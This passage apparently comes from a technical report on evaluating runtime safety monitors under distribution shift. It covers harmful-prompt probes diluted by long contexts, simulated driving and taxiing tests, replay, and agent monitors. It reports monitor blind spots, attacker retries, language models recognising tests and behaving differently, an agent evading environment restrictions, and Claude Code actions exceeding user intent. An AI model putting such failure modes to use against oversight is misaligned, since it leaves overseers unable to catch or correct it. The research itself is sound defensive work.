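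The test results for six of the designs show how little the short prompts reveal about the long ones:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | False alarms, benign security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% | 8.20% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.28% |
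| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% | 4.92% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% | 75.41% |
| Attention, maximum in use | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% | 70.49% |
| Attention, highest short window (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% | 11.48% |

The mean linear probe gives each token a score and averages the scores, which works for short prompts but not for long ones. Suppose the tokens of a harmful request score 9, those of ordinary code score −1, and the threshold is 0. A request of 100 tokens on its own averages 9. If 900,000 tokens of code surround it, the average is

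(100 × 9 − 900,000 × 1)/900,100 ≈ −1.0,

which is almost the same as for the code alone. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but the small weights of hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens still add up, and it missed nearly 88% of the long attacks.

Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem, because surrounding code can't lower a maximum. It creates another, since a long harmless prompt gives the probe many more chances to make a mistake. If each token has a probability p of scoring above the threshold by accident, and the tokens are independent, the chance of at least one accident among n tokens is

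1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at one in a million, this is 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. Real tokens aren't independent, so the exact figures would differ, but the table shows the same tendency. When Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe as usual and switched it to maxima for testing, it caught every long attack but raised false alarms on 44% of the ordinary long prompts. A related design raised them on 82%. Both would have scored perfectly on a test set with long attacks but no ordinary long prompts.

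The selected design is a compromise that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. This reduces the effect of a single stray token and keeps the surrounding code from diluting the score of a harmful passage. The design still missed 26% of the attacks that developed over several turns, and the training data had only 41 examples of such attacks.

Training the attention probe on long prompts worked as well, and cut its miss rate on long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%. But it made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory. Long prompts are also a familiar condition for a probe trained on them, so the 1.34% miss rate is little evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

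Larger classifiers also made errors on shifted prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small language model that the researchers simply asked to classify each prompt, missed 55% of the long attacks. The test also included two sets of jailbreaks, and every classifier missed some of them.

Small differences in the table are not very reliable. The false-alarm rates on benign security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test contained only 61 such conversations. If so, the selected design's rate of 11.48% corresponds to seven false alarms, and the long-trained probe's 4.92% to three.

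### Choosing a threshold, a seed and a design

Developers use validation data to choose among many candidate monitors before testing one, and they may choose badly if that data lacks the shift. In the Gemini results, the plain attention probe has a weighted error of (50 × 0.3 + 5 × 9.98)/55 = 1.2% on the short test prompts, while the same formula gives 1.4% for the selected design. A developer who had only short prompts would pick the plain attention probe, which misses 88% of long attacks, over the selected design, which misses 3%.

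Kramár and colleagues could avoid this mistake because they chose their design after seeing the test results. That is sensible engineering, but once the long prompts have influenced the choice, the error rates on them tend to be lower than they would be on fresh data.

Automated search has the same problem. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The score included some long prompts, so the resulting probe's low miss rate on long attacks, 4.76%, isn't quite a result on an unforeseen condition. The researchers doubt that the overlap had much effect, because they retrained the design on their final data and it also did well on another model with other data.

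A smaller choice is the random seed, which sets a probe's starting values. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. Compared with a typical seed, this reduced the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, but by only 0.3 for the median design. For one design, the chosen seed had a test error of 8.6%, compared with 8.4% for a typical seed and 4.7% for the best. For another, the chosen seed had an error of 4.5%, compared with 7.6% for a typical seed and 2.2% for the best. Nobody could have identified the best seeds without the test data, and the lowest of 100 test errors is partly luck. Even so, the gaps suggest that validation on short prompts was a poor guide to performance on the full test.

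Ranking the candidates by a single test error also depends on how heavily misses are weighted. The stated weight is 5, but the published test errors match the separate error rates only if the weight is 2. Using 5 changes the order of some designs. One design that missed no long attacks but flagged 6.5% of ordinary long prompts has a published test error of 4.5%, worse than the plain attention probe's 3.5%. With a weight of 5, its error would be 5.1%, compared with 7.3% for the attention probe.

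The best type of monitor can also depend on the validation data. *Runtime Input Monitoring of a Reinforcement Learning-Based Agent for Automated Car Parking* (Ballout, Berta and colleagues, 2025) compared three monitors that looked for unusual inputs to a car that had learned to park itself in a driving simulator. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around normal data, Local Outlier Factor checks whether an input lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do, and Isolation Forest measures how few random cuts are needed to separate an input from the rest.

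Ballout and colleagues found that the support vector machine did best when only the test data contained noise, and that Local Outlier Factor did best when the validation data contained noisy inputs too. These results don't settle which monitor a developer should use. Noisy validation data helps if the noise in service resembles it, but the researchers tried only two artificial kinds of noise and say that generalization needs more research.

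Thresholds are the most delicate choice, because a small change in the scores of harmless cases can greatly change the false-alarm rate. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors of an agent that sometimes follows instructions planted in the material it reads. The agent attempted each task ten times, and a task counted towards the false-alarm rate if the monitor flagged any of its safe attempts. Gao set thresholds that should have kept this rate to 10%, but two of the monitors reached 18.7% and 20.0% on the test tasks.

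Another monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent acted unsafely. Gao had planned for at least 40 such tasks and therefore labels the evidence insufficient. This standard is strict, because a monitor that caught 8% or more of such tasks would be unlikely to miss all 38.

Some of these failures can happen without any shift, simply because there are too few harmless examples. Suppose a developer runs a monitor on m independent harmless cases and uses the highest score as the threshold. The true false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α only if all m scores happen to fall below the top α of the distribution, which has a probability of (1 − α)^m. To be 95% sure of staying within the limit, she needs

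(1 − α)^m ≤ 0.05.

A limit of 10% requires at least 29 harmless cases, and a limit of 5% requires at least 59. A limit of 0.5%, which is closer to what a chatbot needs, requires 598. Ten attempts at one task don't count as ten cases, because they resemble each other. In another of Gao's tests, only 23 independent cases were available, so Gao set no threshold.

The calculation assumes that harmless cases after deployment come from the same source as those in the sample. A developer could prepare for cases from other sources by putting one kind of shift in the validation data and keeping a different kind for the final test. Kramár and colleagues partly did this by testing on coding prompts and validating on prompts about other subjects. They suspect that a better mix of validation data would have helped them choose better seeds.

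### Other datasets and another language

Some probes do carry over to new data. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (August 2026) trained probes to recognise when an agent has just read a planted instruction, whether or not the agent then obeys it. They defined 92 settings, each combining a set of tasks, the agent's standing instructions and a kind of planted text. They trained on eight settings, and their strictest test used 16 in which all three elements were new.

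Across eight open models, the best probes had AUROCs between 0.934 and 0.979 on this strict test. A probe on GLM-5.2 still reached 0.944 after training on a single setting. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers used the strict test to decide which layer of each model to report.

All 92 settings came from one benchmark, so Dong and colleagues also tested a probe for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 15,147 examples from two other benchmarks. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.965 without further training. With medium amounts of training data, it did better on these outside examples than on the strict test, so data from another source isn't always the harder test.

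For the test across languages, they made a Chinese copy of the original benchmark and trained probes on one language or both:

| Training language | AUROC on English | AUROC on Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.975 | 0.940 |
| Chinese | 0.953 | 0.976 |
| Both | 0.972 | 0.981 |

Changing the language caused a small loss of two to four points. But the Chinese version kept the structure of the English one, so the test measures only the effect of changing the language. Chinese users would also bring different tasks, documents and writing habits.

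These results look much better than Fomin's, whose probes lost at least 8 points of AUROC on withheld datasets. One likely reason is that Dong and colleagues' probes only had to detect one kind of event at one point in an agent's work, while Fomin's datasets mixed direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, planted instructions and attempts to extract hidden information. Dong and colleagues also found that the performance gap between the training data and the strict test narrowed as they added training examples, which suggests that probes trained on fewer examples relied more on accidental features of the training set.

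Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to detect deception, tested them on three withheld datasets, and found that transfer was uneven. The probes appeared to rely heavily on surface features of their training data. Restricting them to a few well-chosen patterns in the activations brought their performance close to that of probes trained on the test data, but this method requires someone to choose the patterns. When Yoo and Skapars had a language model choose them, the restricted probes closed 78% of the gap on one dataset and 25% on another.

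*ActMap* (2026) describes a detector that uses a language model's activations to judge whether the model's answer is likely to be wrong. After training on one set of short factual questions, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.837 on another. But it performed close to chance when it was trained on short answers and tested on the accuracy of summaries, or the reverse. A developer who tested it only on a second set of short factual questions would have missed this failure.

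Most of these results are AUROCs, so they don't show whether a threshold set on English examples would still work in Chinese. Anyone deploying Dong and colleagues' probe would have to measure its error rates at a fixed threshold in both languages.

### Conditions missing from the set

Every test set described here contains a shift that someone thought of and knew how to produce. Good results on several such shifts are only weak evidence that a monitor is robust in general. The 2021 reconstruction monitor scored 0.81 on snowy traffic signs but −0.28 in fog, and testing it only in snow would have given no reason to expect the lower score.

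A test set built for an expected shift may cover only part of it. The long prompts for the Gemini probes contain code. The ordinary ones average over 900,000 tokens, while the short attacks stay below 10,000. The results therefore provide little evidence about how the probes would handle a 50,000-token legal contract, which many users would also call a long prompt. Vardal and colleagues spread haze evenly over each photograph, but real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. They acknowledge that real degradation is uneven and involves more factors than the two they chose.

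Each added factor multiplies the size of the test set. With five levels per factor, n factors produce 5^n versions of every photograph. Vardal and colleagues generated 102,750 images with two factors, and five would give 12.8 million. Even that larger set would include no signs with stickers on them unless stickers were one of the five factors.

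## Simulated test environments

In a simulator, software draws each camera image from the current state of a virtual world. A network uses that image to steer a virtual car, and the next image shows where the steering took it. A simulator can therefore show whether the car brakes or drifts out of its lane after an alarm, which a set of altered photographs can't.

In simulation, developers can test events that are too dangerous to stage on a real road or too rare to wait for, such as a pedestrian stepping in front of a car in heavy smoke. They also know what is in the scene and whether the car hit anything. And they can run the same scene twice, with and without the monitor, which nobody can do on a real road. If the car crashes only in the run without the monitor, the monitor prevented the crash, which counts toward the safety gain described earlier. If the car was never in danger but stops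 in the run with the monitor, the stop was unnecessary and counts toward the availability cost.

The comparison requires a closed-loop test, in which an alarm triggers an action such as braking and the scene responds. Even in simulators, many tests are open-loop for the monitor, meaning that its alarms don't change what happens next.

### Predicting crashes from simulated drives

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Calzana (2019) built SelfOracle, a monitor for cars that had learned to steer by imitating a human driver. They recorded 124,638 images while driving ten laps on each of three simulated tracks in normal conditions. They used the images to train several versions of the monitor and three steering networks, which could then drive several laps without a mistake.

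The most successful version is an autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds each image, much like the reconstruction monitor in the 2021 benchmark. Its score is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. SelfOracle averages this score over several frames so that one odd frame doesn't set off an alarm.

To choose a threshold without any examples of bad weather, Stocco and Calzana fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the scores on normal images. If F is the cumulative distribution and ε is the false-alarm rate that the developer will accept, the threshold is

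θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε).

With ε at 5%, about 5% of normal scores should exceed it.

The researchers then ran 72 simulations of two laps each, one for every combination of network, track and condition. The eight conditions were normal, changing daylight, rain, snow, fog, and changing daylight combined with rain, snow or fog. The effects grew and faded over 60 seconds, so the cars drove through the same bend in both light and heavy rain. The simulator recorded each time a car hit something or left the road, and put it back on the track.

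For scoring, Stocco and Calzana divided the recorded images into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. A window counted as dangerous if the car crashed or left the road 50 frames after the window ended. An alarm during those 50 frames, which lasted more than four seconds, came too late to count.

The best version flagged 405 of the 526 dangerous windows, or 77%. Its false-alarm rate was 4.6% in normal conditions, close to the planned 5%, but 11.9% in the altered ones. The paper's introduction reports the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, which doesn't match the paper's results. With ε at 1%, the false-alarm rate in normal conditions fell to 0.2%, but the share of dangerous windows flagged fell to 56%.

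The steering networks drove in a closed loop, but the monitor didn't. Stocco and Calzana ran it afterwards on the recorded images, so its alarms never slowed a car. They assumed that an alarm would start a recovery, and therefore left out repeated false alarms that came directly after another one. This changes the result a great deal. A version of the monitor that never raised an alarm had 16,242 safe windows in the altered conditions, while the best version had only 8,649. If the missing 7,593 windows were all repeats, the best version raised an alarm in

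(1,027 + 7,593)/16,242 = 53%

of the safe windows.

The figure that matters depends on what the car does after an alarm. If the driver takes over until the rain stops, the repeated alarms do no further harm, but the car hardly ever drives itself. An open-loop test can't show how much self-driving time the car would lose to alarms.

### Errors that accumulate

The choice between open and closed loops also affects which failures a tester finds. Haq, Shin and colleagues compared the two for three steering networks in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), which calls open-loop tests "offline" and closed-loop tests "online". They used PreScan, a commercial driving simulator, and 90 scenarios that varied 32 attributes such as weather, road type and roadside buildings. Every pair of settings occurred in at least one scenario.

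In the offline test, each network received images from a car that followed the road correctly. A network failed if its steering angle was wrong by 2.5° or more on average. In the online test, each network steered the car and failed if the car strayed more than about a metre from the centre of its lane.

Haq and colleagues chose the two limits to match. At 30 km/h, a car covers 22.5 metres in 2.7 seconds, which is their allowance for a driver's reaction. If it heads 2.5° off course, it moves sideways by

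22.5 × tan 2.5° ≈ 1 metre.

| Steering network | Scenarios failed online | Of these, passed offline | Failed offline only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 76 | 53 | 1 |

The offline test missed between 53% and 79% of the failures. In the two scenarios where a network failed only offline, it nearly failed online too, and the car stayed within the limit only because the road was short.

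In one scenario, the network's steering angle error stayed below 1°, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. Small errors can accumulate in online testing because each one moves the car and the next image starts from its new position, whereas in offline testing each new image shows the car back in the right place, regardless of the network's earlier outputs. A car pointing 1° off course at 30 km/h drifts about 15 centimetres a second, or 1.5 metres in roughly ten seconds.

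Closed-loop tests take a long time to run, so Haq and colleagues looked for conditions in which developers could rely on offline results instead. They ran more than 700 scenarios over about 350 hours. The best rule for predicting that the two tests would agree was right only 71% of the time.

Haq and colleagues tested steering networks, but their result also affects how to score a monitor. Suppose a developer scores a monitor on whether it flags images with a steering error above 2.5°. In the scenario where every error stayed below 1°, a monitor that never raised an alarm would get a perfect score even though the car left its lane.

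### Letting the alarm act

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a Collins Aerospace demonstration that also ran its monitors in a closed loop. A network estimates from camera images how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline, and this estimate guides the steering. Three conventional monitors estimate the same distance independently, one from GPS, one from ordinary image processing and one from motion sensors.

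At each moment, a selector picks the monitor with the most reliable estimate. Another component uses that estimate to predict where the aircraft would stop, and commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. An additional monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, to help decide when the aircraft can speed up again.

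To produce failures on purpose, Cofer had a network trained only on morning images taxi an aircraft at four in the afternoon, first without the monitors and then with them. In the second run, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Ferreira and colleagues report in their survey that the system prevented every runway departure the network would have caused.

That result is hard to interpret without the number of such cases. With 10 independent cases, the true miss rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. With 300, it would be at most 1%. Neither source gives the number of unnecessary stops either, so readers can't calculate how much these stops reduce availability.

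*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports more numbers for a similar task in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. Its monitors test for a shift across a series of images, so they resemble the batch tests described earlier more than a monitor that evaluates a single image. A small network receives two samples and predicts which is more recent. It is right half the time if nothing has changed, and more often if the images have become noisier.

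Each monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. A correct guess multiplies the score by

2e/(1 + e) ≈ 1.46

and a wrong one by

2/(1 + e) ≈ 0.54.

These factors average 1, so with pure guessing the score has no tendency to grow. Such a process is called a martingale, and a theorem about martingales implies that the score has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. Hindy and colleagues raise the alarm at 100.

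They ran two monitors together to tell a failing camera from an unfamiliar place. One watched the images and the other watched the aircraft's estimated position and direction relative to the centreline. The researchers then either added noise to the images or switched to images from a new airport, and counted the images until an alarm. Over 100 trials, the averages were:

| Shift | New monitors | Older method |
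|---|---|---|
| Noisy camera | 14.92 images | 38.10 images |
| New airport | 21.73 images | 62.80 images |

Neither method raised a false alarm when nothing had changed. The result for noise is close to the fastest this design allows, because even a network that always guesses correctly needs 13 images to bring the score above 100.

Hindy and colleagues sampled the 15 images from many taxiing sequences, so the images aren't consecutive video frames and don't correspond to a second or two of taxiing. The researchers recommend such alarms for slower decisions, like replacing a camera or retraining a network, and say that something else must respond immediately to sudden danger.

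In another experiment, the alarms triggered these repairs over 1,000 steps of simulated service, with a shift every 100 steps on average. The aircraft never crashed. When repairs were scheduled instead, it crashed an average of 5.6 times with repairs every 100 steps and 3.8 times with repairs every 50 steps. The 50-step schedule had a lower average error than the monitors, 0.248 compared with 0.281, but a shift just after a repair could lead to a crash within 45 steps. The right repair for each shift was known in advance, an advantage the monitors may lack in service.

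### Searching for failures

A tester still has to choose which conditions to simulate, and some failures occur only when several mild problems coincide. In *SiMOOD*, Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues (2023) automated this choice for an object detector in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They assembled 175 image changes in 15 categories, with several levels of intensity in each category. If each category had the same number of changes, picking one from each would give about 10^16 combinations.

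SiMOOD searches these combinations with a genetic algorithm. Genetic algorithms start with random candidates, keep the ones that score best, and mix and slightly alter those to make new ones. SiMOOD then applies the selected combinations to every frame of a simulated drive and records the hazards that follow.

Some single changes caused failures. For example, the car hit a pedestrian in heavy smoke, and water on the lens made the network detect an object that wasn't there. Combining two changes could also make the network miss a pedestrian it had detected under either one alone, even when the changes were less intense. The order in which SiMOOD applied the changes also affected the image and the outcome. A test set that applies only one change at a time would not reveal these combined effects.

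The search covered one detector and variations on one fixed scenario. It also doesn't estimate how often failures happen, because the algorithm is designed to search for conditions that cause them. Twenty crashes found this way could reflect a common problem or twenty combinations of conditions that no car will ever encounter.

SiMOOD targets the vision network, but a developer could use the same method to test a monitor by searching for combinations in which the network misses the pedestrian and the monitor raises no alarm.

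### Measuring the gap between simulation and reality

Simulated results are useful only if the real system would behave similarly. Whether the images look realistic to a person is a poor guide to this. A tester can instead run the same model on real and simulated images of the same conditions and subtract:

gap = result in simulation − result in reality.

For a monitor, the result would be its miss rate or its false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold.

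TNO, a Dutch research institute, measured the gap for object detectors in 2024. In that study, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues, in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, used video of a road intersection in Eindhoven in four conditions and rebuilt the intersection in a game engine. They ran a small and a large version of the detector YOLOv8 on 60 labelled real frames and 1,000 simulated ones per condition. The scores are average precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector:

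| Condition | Small, real | Small, simulated | Small, gap | Large, real | Large, simulated | Large, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.67 | 0.55 | −0.12 | 0.79 | 0.73 | −0.06 |
| Day with rain | 0.65 | 0.54 | −0.11 | 0.79 | 0.72 | −0.07 |
| Night | 0.64 | 0.36 | −0.28 | 0.76 | 0.56 | −0.20 |
| Night with rain | 0.53 | 0.38 | −0.15 | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 |

For the small detector, the gap is −0.12 by day and −0.28 at night, so a developer cannot correct for it by applying the same adjustment everywhere.

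For the large detector on rainy nights, the gap is only −0.02, but this is probably a coincidence. On the real images, darkness alone lowered the score by 0.03, and adding rain lowered it by another 0.15. In the simulation, darkness lowered it by 0.17, and adding rain raised it slightly. A developer who relied on the simulation would try to improve the detector's performance in the dark and ignore rain, even though rain at night caused most of the drop on the real images.

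Labels can also cause part of a gap between simulated and real results. Fokkinga and colleagues ran the same detectors on KITTI, a collection of recordings from a car in Karlsruhe, and on a virtual copy of five of its scenes. In a crowded street, the simulator labelled 5,327 vehicles, but people labelled only 2,898 in the real images. The simulator labels cars that are almost completely hidden, while people miss some that are partly visible, so the large detector seemed to miss many more vehicles in the simulation and to report many more nonexistent ones in reality. Known ground truth is an advantage of simulation, but it makes the comparison unfair unless both sets of labels follow the same rules.

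### Common scenes and rare ones

The virtual copy of KITTI reproduces the original frame by frame, so a tester can compare the images in pairs. For each pair, she subtracts one score from the other, then checks whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero. The test statistic is

t = average difference / (s/√n),

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of pairs. Both images in a pair show the same scene, so most of the variation in difficulty cancels out, and the test can detect smaller gaps. On a forest road, the large detector scored 0.86 on real images and 0.88 on simulated ones. Comparing the two groups without pairing gave a p-value of 0.145, which is not significant. The paired test gave a p-value below 0.001.

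Still, a statistically significant gap of 0.02 may be too small to matter, and a test with few pairs can miss a large gap. It's more useful to decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable and then count the pairs that stay within it.

Before comparing offline and online tests, Haq and colleagues checked their simulated images against real ones. They generated 100 sunny scenarios at random and found real recordings with similar steering for 92 of them. They then compared each network's average steering error on the real and simulated images. The two errors differed by at most 2.5° in 96% of the pairs for Autumn and 97% for Komanda, but only 66% for Chauffeur. In all of Chauffeur's other pairs, the error was larger in the simulation. They concluded that simulated images could replace real ones.

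All 92 pairs were sunny because the real recordings contained no other weather. The 90 scenarios in the main experiment also included rain, snow and fog, and the paired check does not show that the simulator rendered these well. Fokkinga and colleagues likewise left out the versions of their virtual scenes with other weather and lighting because no matching real images existed.

Developers mainly need simulation for rare conditions, and those are the conditions for which they have the fewest real images to check it against. Taking more pairs from ordinary driving helps very little. Suppose the gap in a monitor's miss rate is one percentage point in clear weather and 50 points in thick fog, and that 1% of scenes are foggy. The average gap is then

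0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 50 ≈ 1.5 points,

which seems harmless. If the developer checks 100 randomly chosen pairs, there is a 37% chance that none of them is foggy. She needs to collect real fog deliberately and report the gap there separately.

For a pedestrian in fog, a tester might use a dummy, or compare fog and pedestrians separately and assume that combining them adds no new error. SiMOOD's results are a reason to doubt that assumption.

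A monitor trained on photographs to flag unfamiliar images might flag every simulated image, foggy or not, and so appear to detect every case of simulated fog. Stocco and Calzana avoided this by training their monitor on simulated images, but its threshold and error rates then don't carry over to a real camera.

### When the simulator is too slow

The gap can also come from timing. *Using simulation*, a University of York guide by Ryan, Fetcher and Imai, describes tests of a self-driving golf cart. The cart detected people and vehicles with cameras, measured distances with the cameras and lidar (a laser scanner), and adjusted its speed accordingly.

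The simulated lidar was too slow to run in full, so the testers kept only the 15 degrees on either side of straight ahead. They considered this acceptable because it didn't affect the cases they wanted to test. But tests in that simulator couldn't show how the full lidar would respond to a cyclist approaching from the side.

Even with the reduced lidar, the system processed only about 57 seconds of data per minute, so it would be half a minute behind after ten minutes. A delay can also cause false alarms in a monitor that checks whether two sensors agree. If the camera image arrives half a second late while the cart approaches a wall at 20 km/h, the two sensors' distance readings differ by almost three metres, even though both sensors work correctly.

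The delays also varied from run to run, so the tests weren't repeatable. Ryan and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to test a new version of the software, because a different result may come from the simulator instead of the new software. Comparing runs of a scene with and without a monitor has the same problem. If the car crashes in only one of the two runs, the reason could be a slightly different delay, so the tester would have to run each version many times and compare the crash rates.

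The team also tested the real cart on rollers in a small room, with panels in place of people and cars. To fit the room, they scaled down the distances at which the cart was supposed to slow or stop. The cart's vision sensors had been fairly accurate at the original distances, but their readings varied widely at the shorter ones, so the test conditions were not realistic even though the hardware was real.

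### Synthetic conversations and staged tasks

For a language model, the simulated environment consists mostly of text. Developers can have a second model play a user who wants help with a cyberattack and responds to the chatbot's answers. They know the conversation is an attack because they gave the simulated user that goal. The long prompts for the Gemini probes were also synthetic, but their text was fixed in advance.

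Developers test a monitor of an agent by simulating a whole task. They might give the agent a mailbox of invented messages, hide an instruction in one of them, and connect a fake payment service that records transfers without moving money. They can run the task with and without the hidden instruction to get a dangerous case and a matching harmless one. Then they can let the monitor block suspicious actions and see whether the agent still finishes its legitimate work.

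As with cars, replaying finished transcripts leaves out the response to an alarm. An attacker whose prompt is blocked can rephrase it and try again. If each attempt has a probability m of getting past the monitor, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − m)^k.

If a monitor misses 10% of attack prompts, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of getting at least one past it. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker may repeat the same mistake or learn from each refusal. A closed-loop test with a persistent simulated attacker would measure the success rate directly, if the simulated attacker is about as skilled as real ones.

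Synthetic text can also differ from real text. A generated request may be tidier than what people type, and an invented company may have only five emails, all of them relevant to the task. Training a classifier to tell synthetic prompts from real ones can help reveal such differences. If its accuracy is well above 50% on equal numbers of both, the prompts contain cues that a monitor could also pick up. Fomin's classifier could nearly always identify a prompt's source dataset, which shows how strong such cues can be.

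Developers also need to compare the monitor's error rates at a fixed threshold, because the classifier's accuracy doesn't measure how much the cues affect the monitor. Tehabsim and colleagues' 2026 comparison of false alarms on curated prompts and real users' prompts is a good example, although the curated prompts came from an existing instruction dataset rather than a simulated user. The gap in the miss rate is harder to measure because it requires a collection of real attacks, which are as scarce as real images of accidents.

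### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a steering network, which doesn't drive more carefully in a simulator, a language model may notice that its simulated mailbox looks artificial and behave differently. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that such recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. Other models may differ. Testers who look for recognition in a model's written reasoning will miss any that it doesn't write down.

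Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the staged tasks it mistakes for real ones and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20.6% of the staged tasks, testers will see misbehaviour in 7.9% of all of them and slightly underestimate how often the model misbehaves. If it recognises nearly every task that offers a chance to do serious harm, testers may never see that kind of misbehaviour, which would leave them no examples on which to measure the monitor's miss rate.

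A probe could also learn to detect tests instead of misbehaviour. If all the examples of misbehaviour come from staged tasks and all the harmless examples come from ordinary traffic, a probe can separate them perfectly by detecting whether the model's activations represent the task as a likely test. It would then miss misbehaviour in real use, where that representation is absent. Developers can reduce this risk by including many staged tasks in which the model does nothing wrong. They can also compare the probe's miss rates on tasks where the model's output mentioned a test and tasks where it didn't.

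## Replayed recordings

In a replay, developers feed recorded sensor data, conversations or agent logs to a new monitor and note when it raises an alarm. With an agent's log, they can stop at each action, give the monitor the log up to that point, and record whether it would have blocked the action. Using recordings of ordinary use largely avoids the problem of models recognising that they are being tested.

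The recording stays the same, so developers can run ten versions of a monitor on the same month of traffic and compare their alarms case by case.

### From recording to report

The car industry has long used replay, and *Hardware Reprocessing / Data Replay*, a guide from the industry standards organisation ASAM, describes the steps. Testers first decide what counts as success, such as the percentage of objects detected, and define the conditions the system is meant for, called its operational design domain. They use that definition to select recordings from what may be petabytes of data, then sort them into test cases. For a monitor in a city car, one test case might contain drives in rain and another drives in low sun.

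The testers then choose a software version, run the recordings through it automatically, and compare its responses with ground-truth labels, which describe what was actually in the scene. The final report includes the logs so engineers can investigate failed tests.

ASAM distinguishes two kinds of replay. Software replay runs the program on ordinary computers and can process many recordings at once, so it suits early development. Hardware replay sends the recordings to the chip that will go into the car, and testers prefer it later in development. Unlike a run on a fast server, it can show whether a monitor keeps up with the camera on that chip. In both kinds, testers can insert faults into the recorded data, such as a dropped sensor signal.

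The choice of recordings determines how much distribution shift the test contains. If the operational design domain excludes fog, the testers won't select any foggy drives, so the replay won't test how the monitor behaves when a car runs into fog anyway.

### Past actions of a coding agent

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested a monitor on its own employees' past traffic. The monitor is part of Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Claude Code normally asks the user to approve risky commands. In "auto mode", a second language model instead reads the user's messages and Claude's actions and decides whether to block each action. A fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags.

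Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates on three collections: 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms, real actions | Missed, real dangerous actions | Missed, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
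| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The complete monitor's miss rate was three times as high for real dangerous actions as for synthetic ones. The two groups contain different kinds of action, so the use of synthetic data doesn't explain the whole gap, but a developer who had only the synthetic leaks would have expected a much lower miss rate.

The 17% miss rate is based on 9 of 52 actions, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used the real dangerous actions to tune the first stage and to decide which parts of the transcript the monitor should read, so the miss rate on new cases may be higher.

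### Silent live trials

In a silent live trial, which engineers often call shadow mode, the new monitor receives current traffic and its alarms are logged, but it can't block anything or alert anyone. This tests the monitor on this week's users and attackers under the actual server load, whereas a replay may use recordings that are a year old.

A silent trial takes longer than a replay, though. If a chatbot receives 100,000 prompts a day and ten in a million are real attacks, it gets one attack a day. A developer would need more than three months to collect 100 attacks, and someone would still have to find them among the other prompts. A replay can process the same amount of traffic in hours. Attacks in a silent trial also succeed unless another safeguard stops them.

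OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes something close to a live trial of a monitor, with a model trained to work on its own for long periods. During limited internal use, the model got around restrictions on its test environment, which earlier evaluations hadn't predicted. OpenAI paused access, built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, and restored limited access. The monitor could pause a session and ask the user to look at it, rather than running silently, so OpenAI could learn how often it interrupted people needlessly. OpenAI has since tuned it to do so less.

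### Alarms that change nothing

Replay is an open-loop test, so it shows when an alarm would have sounded but not what would have happened next.

Suppose a recorded drive ends in a crash, and a new monitor run on the recording raises an alarm three seconds before impact. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about two seconds, so the alarm would have prevented the crash if the brakes had responded within a second. The developer reaches this conclusion by adding a braking calculation to the replay, and the calculation ignores any vehicle close behind.

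Only the first alarm in a recording is easy to interpret. If that alarm would have stopped the car in the second minute, an alarm in the fifth minute is about a scene the car would never have reached.

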